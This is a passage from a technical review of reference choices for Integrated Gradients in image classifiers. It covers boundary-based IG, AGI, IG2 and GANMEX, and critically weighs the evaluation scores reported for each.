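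The plain gradient uses no reference, yet its MIL-AIC is within 0.01 of IG's for all six kinds of slide and both classifiers. IG with an opposite-class reference also barely beats a random ranking on three of the six rows. If the reference helped ordinary IG much, I'd expect IG to score noticeably higher than the gradient in at least one case. This indirect evidence is inconclusive, because IG from a zero vector might do even worse. A fair comparison would also need a different test, since one that starts from opposite-class patches could favour opposite-class references.

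### Background events in particle physics

A study outside imaging does change the reference while keeping the formula fixed. In *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024) trained a network to separate simulated collisions that produce a hypothetical heavy quark (the signal) from ordinary collisions (the background). They compared IG using a zero vector as the reference with IG averaged over 200 background events, 20 from each of ten processes. Zero is a poor stand-in for "no information" here, since some quantities can't be zero and an angle of zero is a specific direction.

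To compare the rankings, Bardhan and colleagues retrained the network on only the top $k$ features. The ranking from the averaged background gave better accuracy than the ranking from zero until $k$ reached about 15. However, retraining shows which features are useful to a new network, and the original network may have relied on others. An ablation test gave no clear pattern, which they attributed mostly to the many features with overlapping information.

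The mix of background events also mattered. With equal weights for the ten processes, the masses of certain particle jets ranked among the top five features, although they hardly separate signal from background. Weighting each process by how often it occurs moved these masses much lower in the ranking and slightly improved accuracy. Both mixes consist of real background events, so comparing them with a zero reference doesn't show whether they did better because they came from the other class or because they were realistic.

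## The nearest image across the decision boundary

If the reference image is a photograph of an orange, its pose and background affect the explanation of an apple photograph. One way to avoid this is to make the reference image from the input. An algorithm changes the pixels of the apple photograph little by little until the classifier predicts a different class. The path then starts from the altered copy, which still shows the apple in the same position on the same kitchen table.

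The change is usually too small to see. Researchers call such an altered image an adversarial example and call an algorithm that searches for one an attack. In *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) found adversarial examples for a standard CIFAR10 network at an average Euclidean distance of 0.12 from the input. This is a root-mean-square change of about 0.002 per colour value, or roughly half a brightness step in an ordinary digital image. By comparison, Shih and colleagues measured a distance of 10.54 to the nearest training image of a chosen other class.

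### Boundary-based Integrated Gradients

Boundary-based Integrated Gradients (BIG), introduced by Wang and colleagues, is ordinary IG with the straight path. Its reference is the closest image that the classifier assigns to any other class.

Finding the exact closest image is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so BIG uses the closest image found by any of several attacks. The main one, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly steps in the direction that most increases the classifier's error and pulls the image back whenever it moves beyond a set distance from the input. Two further attacks, CW and AutoPGD, then search for a closer image. Adding CW cut the average distance from 0.412 to 0.120 on CIFAR10 but made almost no difference on ImageNet.

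The search found an adversarial example for only 72.1% of images on the standard ImageNet network, a ResNet50. For the other 27.9%, every attack failed, so the procedure returned the last image that PGD tried, which is still in the input's own decision region.

To see what integrating from a boundary point measures, note that a ReLU network divides the space of images into many small pieces and is linear within each one. The gradient is constant inside a piece. If the path spends a share $t_k$ of its length in piece $k$, where the gradient is $w_k$, then

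$$\mathrm{BIG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\sum_k t_k\, w_{k,i}.$$

Wang and colleagues describe each $w_k$ as perpendicular to a nearby piece of the decision boundary or to the extension of one. The short path collects gradients only from pieces near the input, while a path from a black image collects them from pieces across the space, many of which may have little to do with the input.

The simplest case is a linear classifier with two classes, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, which answers "apple" when $f$ is positive. The closest boundary point lies straight down the gradient, so

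$$x' = x - \frac{f(x)}{\|w\|^2}\,w, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = f(x)\,\frac{w_i^2}{\|w\|^2}.$$

For an apple, none of these attributions can be negative. Each is proportional to the square of the pixel's weight, so a pixel with three times the weight of another gets nine times the attribution. A pixel's colour affects its attribution only through the total, $f(x)$, so black skin on the killer whale can get credit.

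The fruit classifier shows a weakness of always taking the closest point as the reference. The ideal apple at $(1, 1)$ is equally far from the orange and pepper boundaries. A slightly less red apple, at $(1, 0.99)$, is closer to the orange boundary, so its reference is $(1, 0.5)$ and redness gets the whole attribution of 1.96. For a slightly less round apple, at $(0.99, 1)$, the reference is $(0.5, 1)$ and roundness gets all 1.96. The two apples are nearly identical but get opposite explanations, and the user didn't choose which class either apple was compared with.

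### The objection to constructed references

Sundararajan and colleagues had already warned against adversarial references in the original IG paper. In their example, a picture of something quite different from an elephant, say a microscope, passes their near-zero-score check because a tiny designed perturbation brings its elephant score to zero. The map for an elephant photograph could then contain artefacts of the perturbation, which is one of their reasons for wanting a reference that carries no signal.

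This objection applies more strongly to BIG than to the microscope. The perturbed microscope differs from the elephant mostly in ordinary ways, and the perturbation is only a small part of the difference, whereas in BIG it is the entire difference between the reference and the input. If $x' = x + \delta$, the difference factor is $-\delta_i$, and the map is this factor multiplied by the average gradient at each pixel.

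A boundary reference would also fail the near-zero check. At the boundary, the input's class still ties for the highest score, as with the apple score of 2 at $(1, 0.5)$. The attributions account only for the difference between the class's score at the input and its score at the boundary.

Wang and colleagues defend such references by arguing that an explanation should describe the decision boundary, since the classifier's answer depends on which side the input falls. For a linear classifier, they regard the direction perpendicular to the boundary as the only faithful explanation, and the smallest adversarial perturbation points in that direction. On this view, the perturbation is evidence about the classifier even if it looks like static to a person.

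The test used 1,500 correctly classified ImageNet pictures with hand-drawn boxes around the objects. The table gives four scores, all higher for better maps. "Overlap" compares the box with the area of positive attribution, and "inside box" is the share of positive attribution that falls within the box. "Positive share" is the positive part of all attribution within the box, and "concentration" is higher when attribution clusters around its centre. The figure before each slash is for a standard ResNet50, and the figure after it is for a ResNet50 trained to resist attacks.

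| Method | Overlap | Inside box | Positive share | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG | 0.38 / 0.39 | 0.54 / 0.74 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 4.35 / 5.03 |
| IG from a zero image | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.50 / 0.65 | 0.51 / 0.65 | 3.97 / 4.37 |
| Gradient averaged over noisy copies | 0.34 / 0.34 | 0.55 / 0.62 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 4.06 / 4.23 |
| Gradient at the input | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.47 / 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 3.92 / 4.10 |
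| Gradient at the boundary point | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.47 / 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 3.88 / 4.12 |

BIG beats IG with a zero image as the reference on every score. On the standard network, though, its lead inside the box is only 0.04, and the noise-averaged gradient, which needs no reference, does as well as BIG.

The large lead in positive share is weaker evidence than it seems. In the linear case, a reference straight down the gradient makes each pixel's attribution proportional to its squared weight, so every attribution is positive whether or not the pixel shows the object. Squaring the weights would also make a map look more concentrated. Wang and colleagues suggest that the choice of reference may account for part of BIG's lead on these two scores.

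The last two rows are hard to reconcile with the claim that the boundary matters. If the direction of the nearest boundary were the better explanation, the gradient at the boundary point should do better than the gradient at the input, but it doesn't. Wang and colleagues conclude that one piece of the boundary is too little and that the path helps by collecting several. But BIG also multiplies the gradient by the perturbation, and we can't separate the two effects using these scores.

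One photograph of a black dog and a white dog allows a direct check. The classifier labeled it "Labrador retriever". With a black reference, IG assigned attribution to the white dog, while BIG put most of the attribution on the black dog. Removing the black dog changed the label to "English foxhound", and removing the white dog left it unchanged. BIG was therefore right about what the classifier used, though this is a single example. Box scores can't show what the classifier used, because they count a highlight on the background as a mistake even when the classifier relies on the background.

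### Networks trained to resist attacks

Another reply to the objection is that adversarial perturbations look meaningless only because standard networks respond to patterns that people can't see. Adversarial training reduces this. As *Interpretable Computer Vision Models through Adversarial Training* (2023) sets out, it replaces the usual training goal with

$$\min_W \max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; l\big(F(x + \delta, W),\, y\big),$$

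where $W$ stands for the network's parameters, $y$ is the correct label, $l$ is the error and $\Delta$ is the set of allowed perturbations. The inner step looks for the worst small perturbation of each training image, and the outer step adjusts the network to classify even that image correctly. The allowed perturbations have to stay small, since a large one could turn the picture into a different object.

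Wang and colleagues link this training to readable maps through a short inequality. Suppose the gradient changes slowly near the input, so that moving a distance $d$ changes it by at most $\lambda d$. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient at the input, $x'$ the closest boundary point and $n$ the gradient there, which they take as the boundary's perpendicular direction. Then

$$\|n - g(x)\| \le \lambda\,\|x - x'\|.$$

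The inequality follows from the assumption. When $\lambda$ is small, the gradient at the input is close to the gradient at the boundary, so even a plain gradient map describes the nearby boundary. The paper cites earlier work that links slowly changing gradients to resistance to attacks, which connects the result to adversarial training.

This argument has a gap for classifiers with several classes. The boundary between two classes is where their scores tie, so the gradient of the score difference is perpendicular to it, but $n$ is the gradient of only one score. In the fruit classifier, with roundness as the first coordinate, the apple score has gradient $(2, 4)$ at the boundary point $(1, 0.5)$. The boundary there is the line $c = 1/2$, whose perpendicular is $(0, 1)$. The inequality still limits how much the gradient changes, but that gradient isn't always perpendicular to the boundary.

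In the ImageNet experiments, the average distance between the input's gradient and the boundary point's gradient was 8.48 for the standard network and 0.41 for the network with the strongest effect, which was trained against perturbations of Euclidean size up to 3. The distance between ordinary IG and BIG fell from 17.07 to 0.69. These are absolute distances, so smaller gradients in the second network could explain part of the fall.

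The box scores support the reply more clearly. Adversarial training raised the share of positive attribution inside the box from 0.54 to 0.74 for BIG and from 0.50 to 0.65 for IG from a zero image. The gain for IG was much larger than the gain from switching to a boundary reference on the standard network. Wang and colleagues conclude that IG on an adversarially trained network gives effectively the same explanations as BIG with less computation, but BIG still scores 0.09 higher on that network, which suggests that the reference still matters.

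*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) gives a different explanation that doesn't involve decision boundaries. It shows that adversarial training tends to shrink the weights of features that are weak compared with the size of the allowed perturbation. In a one-layer network, IG multiplies each feature's difference from the reference by its weight and by a number common to all features. A feature with zero weight therefore gets zero attribution whatever the reference, and a network with few large weights gives a sparse map. Both mechanisms could operate in a deep network.

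Either way, adversarial training produces a different classifier, whose maps don't explain the original network's decisions. It can help someone who is still choosing which network to deploy, but the original objection remains for anyone who has to explain an existing standard network.

### A curved path to each of several classes

The nearest boundary point leaves the choice of the other class to chance. In *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration*, Pan, Li and Zhu (2021) instead move the input towards many classes in turn and add up the results. Their method, AGI, starts from a property of probabilities. All the class probabilities sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero, and for the predicted class $t$

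$$\nabla f_t(x) = -\sum_{j \neq t} \nabla f_j(x).$$

Any change that raises the predicted class's probability therefore lowers the combined probability of the other classes by the same amount. For this reason, Pan and colleagues explain "why a koala?" by adding up the explanations for "why a koala and not a polecat?" and the same question about other classes.

For each other class $j$, AGI repeats three steps:

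1. Compute the gradient of class $j$'s probability and move every pixel by 0.05 in the direction that raises it.
2. Multiply each pixel's move by the gradient of the predicted class's probability, reverse the sign, and add the result to that pixel's attribution.
3. Stop when the classifier answers $j$, or after a maximum number of steps.

The direction changes at every step, so the path through the space of images bends. The reference is the image where the path stops, so it doesn't have to be chosen in advance. ImageNet would require 999 such paths per picture, one for each other class, so the experiments use a random sample of up to 20 classes.

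With the fruit classifier, the path towards orange lowers redness from 1 to 0.5 and gives attributions of $(0, 2)$, provided that roundness can't exceed 1. The path towards pepper gives $(2, 0)$. Their sum is $(2, 2)$, the same as IG from black, and small changes to the apple no longer flip the explanation. This stability comes from the summing, because each curve still ends at one constructed image. Like averaging over oranges and peppers, summing also hides the specific comparisons of apple with orange and apple with pepper.

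The curve generally doesn't correspond to a straight line in the network's last hidden layer, although Pan and colleagues justify it by arguing that it does. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of that layer's features with respect to the pixels, and $w$ is the direction in feature space that raises class $j$ fastest, then the steepest step in pixel space is $J^\top w$. This moves the features by $J J^\top w$, which usually points in a different direction from $w$. The algorithm also rounds every pixel's move to the same size, which bends the path further.

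The scores come from 1,000 ImageNet pictures and two older networks. The insertion test adds the highest-ranked pixels to a blank image first, and a high score means the network predicts the correct class early. The deletion test removes the highest-ranked pixels first, and a low score is better.

| Test and network | IG from black | Plain gradient | AGI, 1 class | AGI, 5 classes | AGI, 20 classes |
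|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, InceptionV3 | 0.294 | 0.537 | 0.408 | 0.503 | 0.561 |
| Insertion, ResNet152 | 0.262 | 0.407 | 0.405 | 0.475 | 0.503 |
| Deletion, InceptionV3 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.048 |
| Deletion, ResNet152 | 0.030 | 0.056 | 0.044 | 0.052 | 0.060 |

AGI nearly doubles IG's insertion score but does worse on deletion, and adding classes widens both gaps. Pan and colleagues give little weight to deletion scores this small because removing pixels can act like an attack. The plain gradient compares better with AGI than IG does. It beats AGI with a single class on InceptionV3 and comes within 0.024 of AGI with 20 classes.

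Each single-class map is a one-vs-one explanation, and these maps can differ visibly. For a koala on a tree, the path towards "toilet tissue" highlighted only the animal, while the path towards "polecat" also highlighted part of the trunk. Pan and colleagues suggest that the trunk counts against a polecat because polecats don't live in trees. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by removing the trunk.

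It is unclear whether AGI's curved path improves its maps. When Pan and colleagues replaced the curve with a straight line from the same adversarial examples, the maps looked sparser, with high attributions scattered instead of gathered on the object, but they compared the maps only by eye. In Wang and colleagues' box test on the standard network, BIG's straight path beat AGI on all four scores, for instance by 0.54 to 0.48 inside the box. On the adversarially trained network, AGI tied on overlap and did worse on the other three. The two methods also use different references, so the test doesn't show which path is better, but it gives no evidence that AGI's curve is an advantage.

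Curved paths can also treat interchangeable features unequally. In the fruit classifier, the path that raised roundness before redness did this. Wang and colleagues consider this a weakness of AGI.

*Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) still recommends adversarial references, on the grounds that the network defines its own adversarial examples and so removes the ambiguity of choosing a reference. But the choice of attack leaves some ambiguity, because adding CW to the search moved BIG's CIFAR10 references much closer to the input.

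### Letting a real image guide the path

Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG2*, also worry about adversarial references, which they call usually unrealistic. Their method returns to using a real image of another class, but only to guide changes to the input, not as the start of the path.

Let $h(x)$ be the activations in the network's next-to-last layer, and let $x^r$ be the guide, for example a photograph of an orange. IG2 changes the apple photograph step by step so as to shrink the distance $\|h(x) - h(x^r)\|$. The image where this search ends is the reference, and the images along the way form the path. Once the search is over, IG2 adds up a product of two gradients over the $k$ images:

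$$\mathrm{IG2}_i(x) = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \frac{\partial f(x^{(j)})}{\partial x_i} \times \frac{\partial \|h(x^{(j)}) - h(x^r)\|^2}{\partial x_i} \times \frac{\eta}{W_j}.$$

Here $x^{(j)}$ is an image on the path, $\eta$ is the step size, and $W_j$ rescales the second gradient so that every step has the same length. A pixel scores high if it both affects the apple score and separates the apple from the orange inside the network. In practice, Zhuo and Ge average the result over several guides.

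IG2 deals with the mismatched poses of real reference images by using those images as guides instead of direct references. Zhuo and Ge used it to explain a classifier's predictions for handwritten 1s in different positions, with 7s as guides. The highlights moved with the 1, marking where an extra stroke would turn it into a 7. With the same 7s as direct references, Expected Gradients compared the digits pixel by pixel and often highlighted areas unrelated to that difference.

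The claim that IG2's references are realistic is harder to accept. The search only asks for matching activations, and many unnatural images could have the same activations as a real orange. A small example from Zhuo and Ge shows how weak this requirement is. For the function $\max(x_1, x_2 - 1)$, the input $(3, 3)$ and the guide $(0, 0)$, the search stops at $(0, 1)$ because the output there already equals the guide's. $x_2$ gets some attribution on the IG2 path, but would get none on a straight line to $(0, 0)$. Zhuo and Ge acknowledge that the search works like an adversarial attack without the usual limit on the size of the change.

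On ImageNet with the older network Inception-v3, IG2 did clearly better than EG when both used the same kind of other-class images as references. Agreement with human outlines of the object, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, was 0.805 for IG2, 0.666 for EG and 0.536 for IG with a black reference image. In a test that added the highest-ranked pixels first, IG2 scored 0.656, EG 0.557 and IG 0.476. But when the highest-ranked pixels were deleted first, IG2 and EG were almost level, at 0.115 and 0.116. In later work, IG2 did poorly on medical images.

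Another experiment separates the reference from the path. It uses wafer maps, which are images of faults on silicon wafers, with defect-free wafers as guides.

| Path | Reference | Agreement with outlines | Adding pixels (higher is better) | Deleting pixels (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | black | 0.732 | 0.829 | 0.061 |
| Straight | training images | 0.810 | 0.777 | 0.053 |
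| Straight | IG2's reference | 0.845 | 0.842 | 0.041 |
| IG2's path | IG2's reference | 0.849 | 0.898 | 0.036 |

With a straight path, the constructed reference beats black on all three scores. Curving the path then adds little agreement with the outlines but clearly improves the score for adding pixels, which is the best evidence that a curved path can help. However, the benefit depends on the curve. On the path used by another method, Guided IG, the same constructed reference reached an agreement of only 0.781, compared with 0.804 for training images.

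The comparison with training images is less secure. In the main wafer results, EG scored 0.850, 0.883 and 0.038 with defect-free wafers as references. All three scores are better than those of the constructed reference on a straight path, so at least on wafers, real images from the right class did at least as well without any attack.

The guide's class also matters, as it does for an ordinary reference. In ImageNet pictures with distracting objects, such as a saxophone with its player, agreement was 0.905 with guides from closely related classes and 0.864 with guides from unrelated ones. On plain backgrounds, unrelated guides did better, with 0.781 against 0.755. Zhuo and Ge found that close rival classes produce cleaner but less complete maps.

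### A real example near the threshold

The reference can also be an existing example near the boundary instead of a constructed one. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) explain classifiers that separate attacks on computer networks from normal traffic. Their data are tables in which each row describes a connection. They use a training row near the decision threshold as the reference for IG. Such a row can't contain a designed perturbation, and it avoids the impossible combinations of values that a row of zeros may have. However, it may differ from the input in many irrelevant ways, as the nearest training photograph did.

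Using the near-threshold row as the reference gave mixed results. El-Mahmoud and colleagues attacked the inputs, repaired any values that broke the rules of network traffic, and measured how similar the attributions stayed. IG with the near-threshold row scored 0.413, the second highest of eight methods. But its average faithfulness was 0.43, compared with 0.57 for IG from zeros. Faithfulness here is the correlation between attributions and the effect of replacing top-ranked features by their means. For DeepLIFT, a relative of IG that compares activations at the input and the reference, the same kind of row raised faithfulness from 0.51 to 0.54. The two versions of IG also differ in how the path handles features such as the protocol, which can't take values halfway between two options, so IG's drop in faithfulness may not be due to the reference alone.

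## GANMEX and references generated in a named class

GANMEX, which Shih and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2021, trains a network to generate a reference image that belongs to another class but otherwise resembles the input. For a photograph of an apple on a kitchen table, the reference could be an orange on the same table, in the same place and at the same size. Training sets rarely contain such an image. A photograph of an orange on its tree has a different background, and an adversarial copy of the apple photograph keeps the background but still looks like an apple. IG still follows the straight line from the reference to the input, and the output it explains is the score difference between the two classes.

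### The closest realistic image of the target class

Call the class that the user wants to compare with the target class, $t$, and let $G_t$ be the set of all realistic images of that class, whether or not anyone has photographed them. Shih and colleagues define the ideal reference for an input $x$ as

$$B_t(x) = \arg\min_{\tilde{x} \in G_t} \|x - \tilde{x}\|,$$

the closest realistic image of the target class. This definition combines three requirements: the classifier must assign the reference to the target class, the reference must be realistic, and it must be close to the input. Dropping any one of them causes a different problem:

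- Without the target class, the closest realistic image to a photograph is the photograph itself. Every difference factor is then zero and the map is blank.
- Without realism, the closest image is an adversarial example. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, describe this as a common failure of gradient-based searches for counterfactual images.
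- Without closeness, any photograph of an orange qualifies, including the one on the tree.

In their conference slides, Shih and colleagues equate the three requirements with those of a counterfactual explanation. Zhuo and Ge later took almost the same list from the counterfactual literature.

Nobody can search the set of all realistic oranges, so GANMEX starts from a softer version:

$$B_t(x) = \arg\min_{\tilde{x}} \big( \|x - \tilde{x}\| - \log R(\tilde{x}) - \log S_t(\tilde{x}) \big).$$

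Here $R(\tilde{x})$ is the probability that the image is realistic, and $S_t(\tilde{x})$ is the classifier's probability for the target class. Each of the three requirements is now a penalty, and the reference depends on the penalties' weights.

The fruit classifier shows how much this matters. Turn its scores into probabilities by dividing each by their sum, treat every fruit as equally realistic, and multiply the distance by a weight $\lambda \ge 1$. Starting from the ideal apple at $(1, 1)$, the best reference keeps full roundness and lowers redness by some amount $u$. The probability of "orange" there is exactly $u$, so we minimise

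$$\lambda u - \log u, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad u = 1/\lambda.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the reference is the ideal orange, and redness gets 8 points of the score difference. With $\lambda = 2$, the reference is on the decision boundary, and redness gets 4. With $\lambda$ above 2, the reference is still classified as an apple. The classifier is the same in every case, so the points redness gets depend on the $\lambda$ someone chooses.

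### Training the generator

GANMEX builds on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which two networks are trained against each other: a generator produces images, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. StarGAN, a GAN from 2017, uses a single generator for all classes. The generator takes an image and a class and redraws the image in that class. StarGAN also has a class discriminator, which learns to recognise the classes using the training labels.

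Shih and colleagues made two changes to StarGAN. They replaced its class discriminator with the classifier they wanted to explain, and they added a penalty for moving away from the input. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The generator takes a training image $x$ and a target class $t$ and produces an altered image $\tilde{x}$.
2. The discriminator estimates the probability $D(\tilde{x})$ that the altered image is real.
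3. The explained classifier, whose weights stay fixed, computes $S_t(\tilde{x})$.
4. The generator translates $\tilde{x}$ back into the original class $o$, giving $G(\tilde{x}, o)$.
5. The generator's weights change so as to reduce the loss below, and the discriminator's weights change so as to separate real images from generated ones.

The generator's loss is

$$\lambda_{\text{src}} \log\big(1 - D(\tilde{x})\big) - \lambda_{\text{cls}} \log S_t(\tilde{x}) + \lambda_{\text{rec}} \|x - G(\tilde{x}, o)\|_1 + \lambda_{\text{sim}} \|x - \tilde{x}\|_1 .$$

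| Term | What lowers it | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda_{\text{src}}$ | the discriminator takes the image for a real one | realistic |
| $\lambda_{\text{cls}}$ | the explained classifier assigns it to the target class | target class |
| $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ | few and small pixel changes | close to the input |
| $\lambda_{\text{rec}}$ | translating back recovers the input | none; it helps training converge |

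The two distances add up absolute pixel differences, because squared differences tend to make generated images blurry.

The reconstruction term, which StarGAN already had, doesn't by itself keep the reference close to the input, as an experiment with coloured digits shows. Shih and colleagues gave each MNIST digit a random colour, red, green or blue, so that colour carried no information about the label. A good reference for a red 0 would be a red 6, for example. They trained generators with both the reconstruction and similarity terms, with each term alone and with neither. Only the two generators with the similarity term kept the colour. A generator that turns red digits green and green digits red can undo its own changes perfectly, so the reconstruction term doesn't penalise it.

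The weights also had to be balanced on house numbers. Some digits didn't change class when the classifier's score had too little weight, and the images became noisy and unrealistic when it had too much. The noise is consistent with the generator drifting towards adversarial examples. Too much weight on similarity left the reference too much like the input, as happens with the fruit classifier when $\lambda$ exceeds 2.

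On house numbers, the finished references averaged a Euclidean distance of 3.42 from their inputs, compared with 5.94 for the nearest training image. On CIFAR10 the averages were 6.89 and 10.54, and on MNIST both were about 7.2. The CIFAR10 references were still more than 50 times as far from their inputs as the adversarial examples that Wang and colleagues found for a different network. Some of that distance is necessary for the references to look realistic. Nobody knows how much of it a better generator could remove, because the closest realistic image is unknown.

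Training on one graphics processor of the time took from 5 hours for MNIST to 24 hours for CIFAR10. Generating each reference then took less than a tenth of a second.

### Subtracting the scores with a black reference

Shih and colleagues reject keeping the black reference and using IG to explain $S_o - S_t$, the original class's score minus the target's, although this would take much less computation. They expect the target score to stay near zero along the path, so subtracting its map would change almost nothing.

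This argument needs more than low target scores at the two ends of the path. The fruit classifier was an exception because its orange score rises and then falls between black and the apple. The map for orange is therefore $(2, -2)$, which sums to zero but isn't blank, so subtracting it changes the explanation.

A black image can also be a poor starting point for the argument in a real network. Its class probabilities must sum to 1, so with ten classes at least one has a probability of 0.1 or more. If the user names that class as the target, its score must fall somewhere along the path to an input confidently classified as another class, so its map can't be blank.

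The argument held up well on the networks that Shih and colleagues tested. With a black reference, their example maps changed only slightly between target classes, and each looked much like the average over all targets. With GANMEX references, the maps differed more between targets. For the question "why 0 and not 6?", the generated reference kept the C-shaped stroke that the two digits share, erased the top right of the 0 and closed the lower loop, and the map highlighted those changes.

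The same comparison can help with misclassified images. If a classifier mistakes a ship for an airplane, a reference in the "ship" class gives a map that explains the choice of airplane over ship. Shih and colleagues report that such maps highlighted the ship's pointed front and the missing sea horizon. They didn't edit those areas to see whether the prediction changed, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

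### Objects pasted onto scenes

Each picture in BAM is an object pasted onto a scene, so attributions can be checked against a known difference between two classes. Shih and colleagues used four classes, pairing a pizza or a stop sign with a bedroom or a bamboo forest. When the input is a pizza in a bedroom, the attribution should fall on the object if the target is a stop sign in a bedroom, and on the scene if the target is a pizza in a bamboo forest.

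Their score is the average absolute attribution of pixels in the shared area, divided by the average in the area that differs. Lower scores are better, and a map that gives every pixel the same attribution scores 1. All four columns below use IG or class-restricted EG.

| What differs | Black | Nearest training image | EG, target class only | GANMEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 0.711 | 0.850 | 0.610 | 0.459 |
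| Scene | 2.440 | 1.254 | 1.074 | 1.027 |
| Overall | 1.591 | 0.852 | 0.846 | 0.747 |

GANMEX has the best score in every row and leads clearly when the object differs. When the scene differs, it scores 1.027 against 1.074 for EG, which needs no generator. Both scores are slightly worse than a uniform map's, so neither method concentrated attribution on the scene. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that all the methods focused too much on the object.

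The published scores for the nearest training image are inconsistent. For the other three references, the overall score is within 0.02 of the mean of the two rows above it, but for the nearest image the overall score is 0.852 and the mean is 1.052. An object score of 0.450 instead of 0.850 would resolve the discrepancy, and the nearest image would then narrowly beat GANMEX on objects. If the overall score is the misprint instead, the nearest image did much worse than EG.

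The test also favours GANMEX by construction. If the generator leaves the bedroom unchanged, the difference factor there is zero, so the attribution is zero too, regardless of how the classifier uses the bedroom. A low score therefore shows that the generator changed the right part of the picture, but it is weaker evidence that the map describes the classifier, which might distinguish a bedroom from a bamboo forest by a small patch of wall.

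Shih and colleagues compared the results by eye on photographs of apples and oranges. With black and white references, attribution often fell on the background. A blurred reference highlighted the fruits' edges, while GANMEX highlighted the whole fruit. They consider the GANMEX result correct because they expected a good classifier to rely on colour. With only two classes, "why apple?" and "why apple and not orange?" are the same question, so in their view the better reference also helps with ordinary explanations.

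Tests that change pixels and measure the classifier's response gave less favourable results. These are the scores for IG with two kinds of reference and for EG restricted to the target class.

| Test | Dataset | Nearest training image | EG, target class only | GANMEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invert the top 100 pixels (higher is better) | MNIST | 1.249 | 1.260 | 1.421 |
| | SVHN | 0.861 | 0.878 | 0.921 |
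| | CIFAR10 | 0.485 | 0.516 | 0.494 |
| Change one pixel at a time (higher is better) | MNIST | 0.224 | 0.407 | 0.280 |
| | SVHN | 0.265 | 0.548 | 0.270 |
| | CIFAR10 | 0.028 | 0.054 | 0.027 |
| Remove top pixels and retrain (higher is better) | MNIST | 0.295 | 0.211 | 0.249 |

GANMEX did best at finding the most important pixels on the two digit datasets, but EG did better on CIFAR10, the only one of the three with photographs of varied objects. EG also did better on all the single-pixel tests, by a factor of about two on house numbers and CIFAR10. Shih and colleagues put more weight on tests of where the attribution falls, because those have a known answer. But that answer describes the images, while the pixel tests at least measure how the classifier responds.

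### Does a changing reference make the randomisation check easier?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a simple test of attribution methods that replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer from the output downwards, and recomputes the map. The weights contain what the network has learned, so a map that hardly changes can't be much use for debugging.

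Shih and colleagues ran the layer-by-layer randomisation test on MNIST. With a black reference, the maps from IG, DeepLIFT and occlusion (which replaces pixels one at a time) kept the shape of the digit even after randomisation. The maps from class-restricted EG changed more but still roughly showed the digit. With GANMEX references, the maps broke up as more layers became random, so they conclude that only the GANMEX versions passed. They support this with example images and don't report a similarity score.

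The black reference does badly here largely because of the difference factor, the input minus the reference. An MNIST digit is white on black, so this factor is zero everywhere except on the digit, and changing the weights cannot move attribution elsewhere. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) shows the same effect for maps that multiply the gradient by the input, where the outline of a bird stays visible throughout the randomisation of the weights.

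With GANMEX, randomising the classifier changes the map in two ways:

$$\big(x_i - B_{t,i}(x; S)\big) \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial (S_o - S_t)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

Randomizing the weights of the classifier $S$ changes the gradients, whichever reference is used. With GANMEX, it also changes the reference $B_t(x; S)$, because the generator learns from $S$. The region that the randomized classifier labels "6" no longer has much to do with sixes, so the generator learns to produce something else. The map could therefore change a great deal even if the accumulated gradients stayed the same.

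An ablation suggests that GANMEX's maps change thoroughly when the classifier is randomised mostly because its references change too. Shih and colleagues trained a similar GAN with its own class discriminator instead of the explained classifier. For the intact classifier, its references looked much like GANMEX's. When they randomised the classifier, these references stayed the same, and so did the maps. Black references, EG's training images and the stand-alone GAN's images don't depend on the classifier, and the digit remained at least roughly visible in the maps made with each of them.

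Shih and colleagues conclude instead from the ablation that a generator trained without the classifier gives explanations that aren't specific to that classifier, which is a good reason to include it in the training. A GANMEX reference shows what the classifier accepts as a 6. But when the classifier is part of the training, passing the check mainly shows that the generator responded to it, and the attributions computed from a given reference may be as insensitive as before.

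A change in the reference needn't be informative either. Suppose a method used the classifier's weights to seed a random number generator and took the resulting static as its reference. New weights would give new static and a different map, yet the reference would explain nothing. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove a general version of this point for SSIM, the usual measure of similarity between maps. One factor in SSIM is

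$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of zero, so the factor is close to zero and the method gets an excellent score. Binder and colleagues conclude that the check can't separate the effect of the random weights from noise in the method and shouldn't rank methods.

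They also show that a faithful map should partly survive randomising the network's upper layers. If the lower layers ignore a patch of lake, random weights in the upper layers can't make the network respond to it, so the patch should have little attribution both before and after randomisation. In their experiments, some methods that did poorly on the randomisation check clearly beat IG at predicting the effect of covering parts of the picture. They cite earlier work in which IG passed the check once the comparison accounted for the signs of the attributions.

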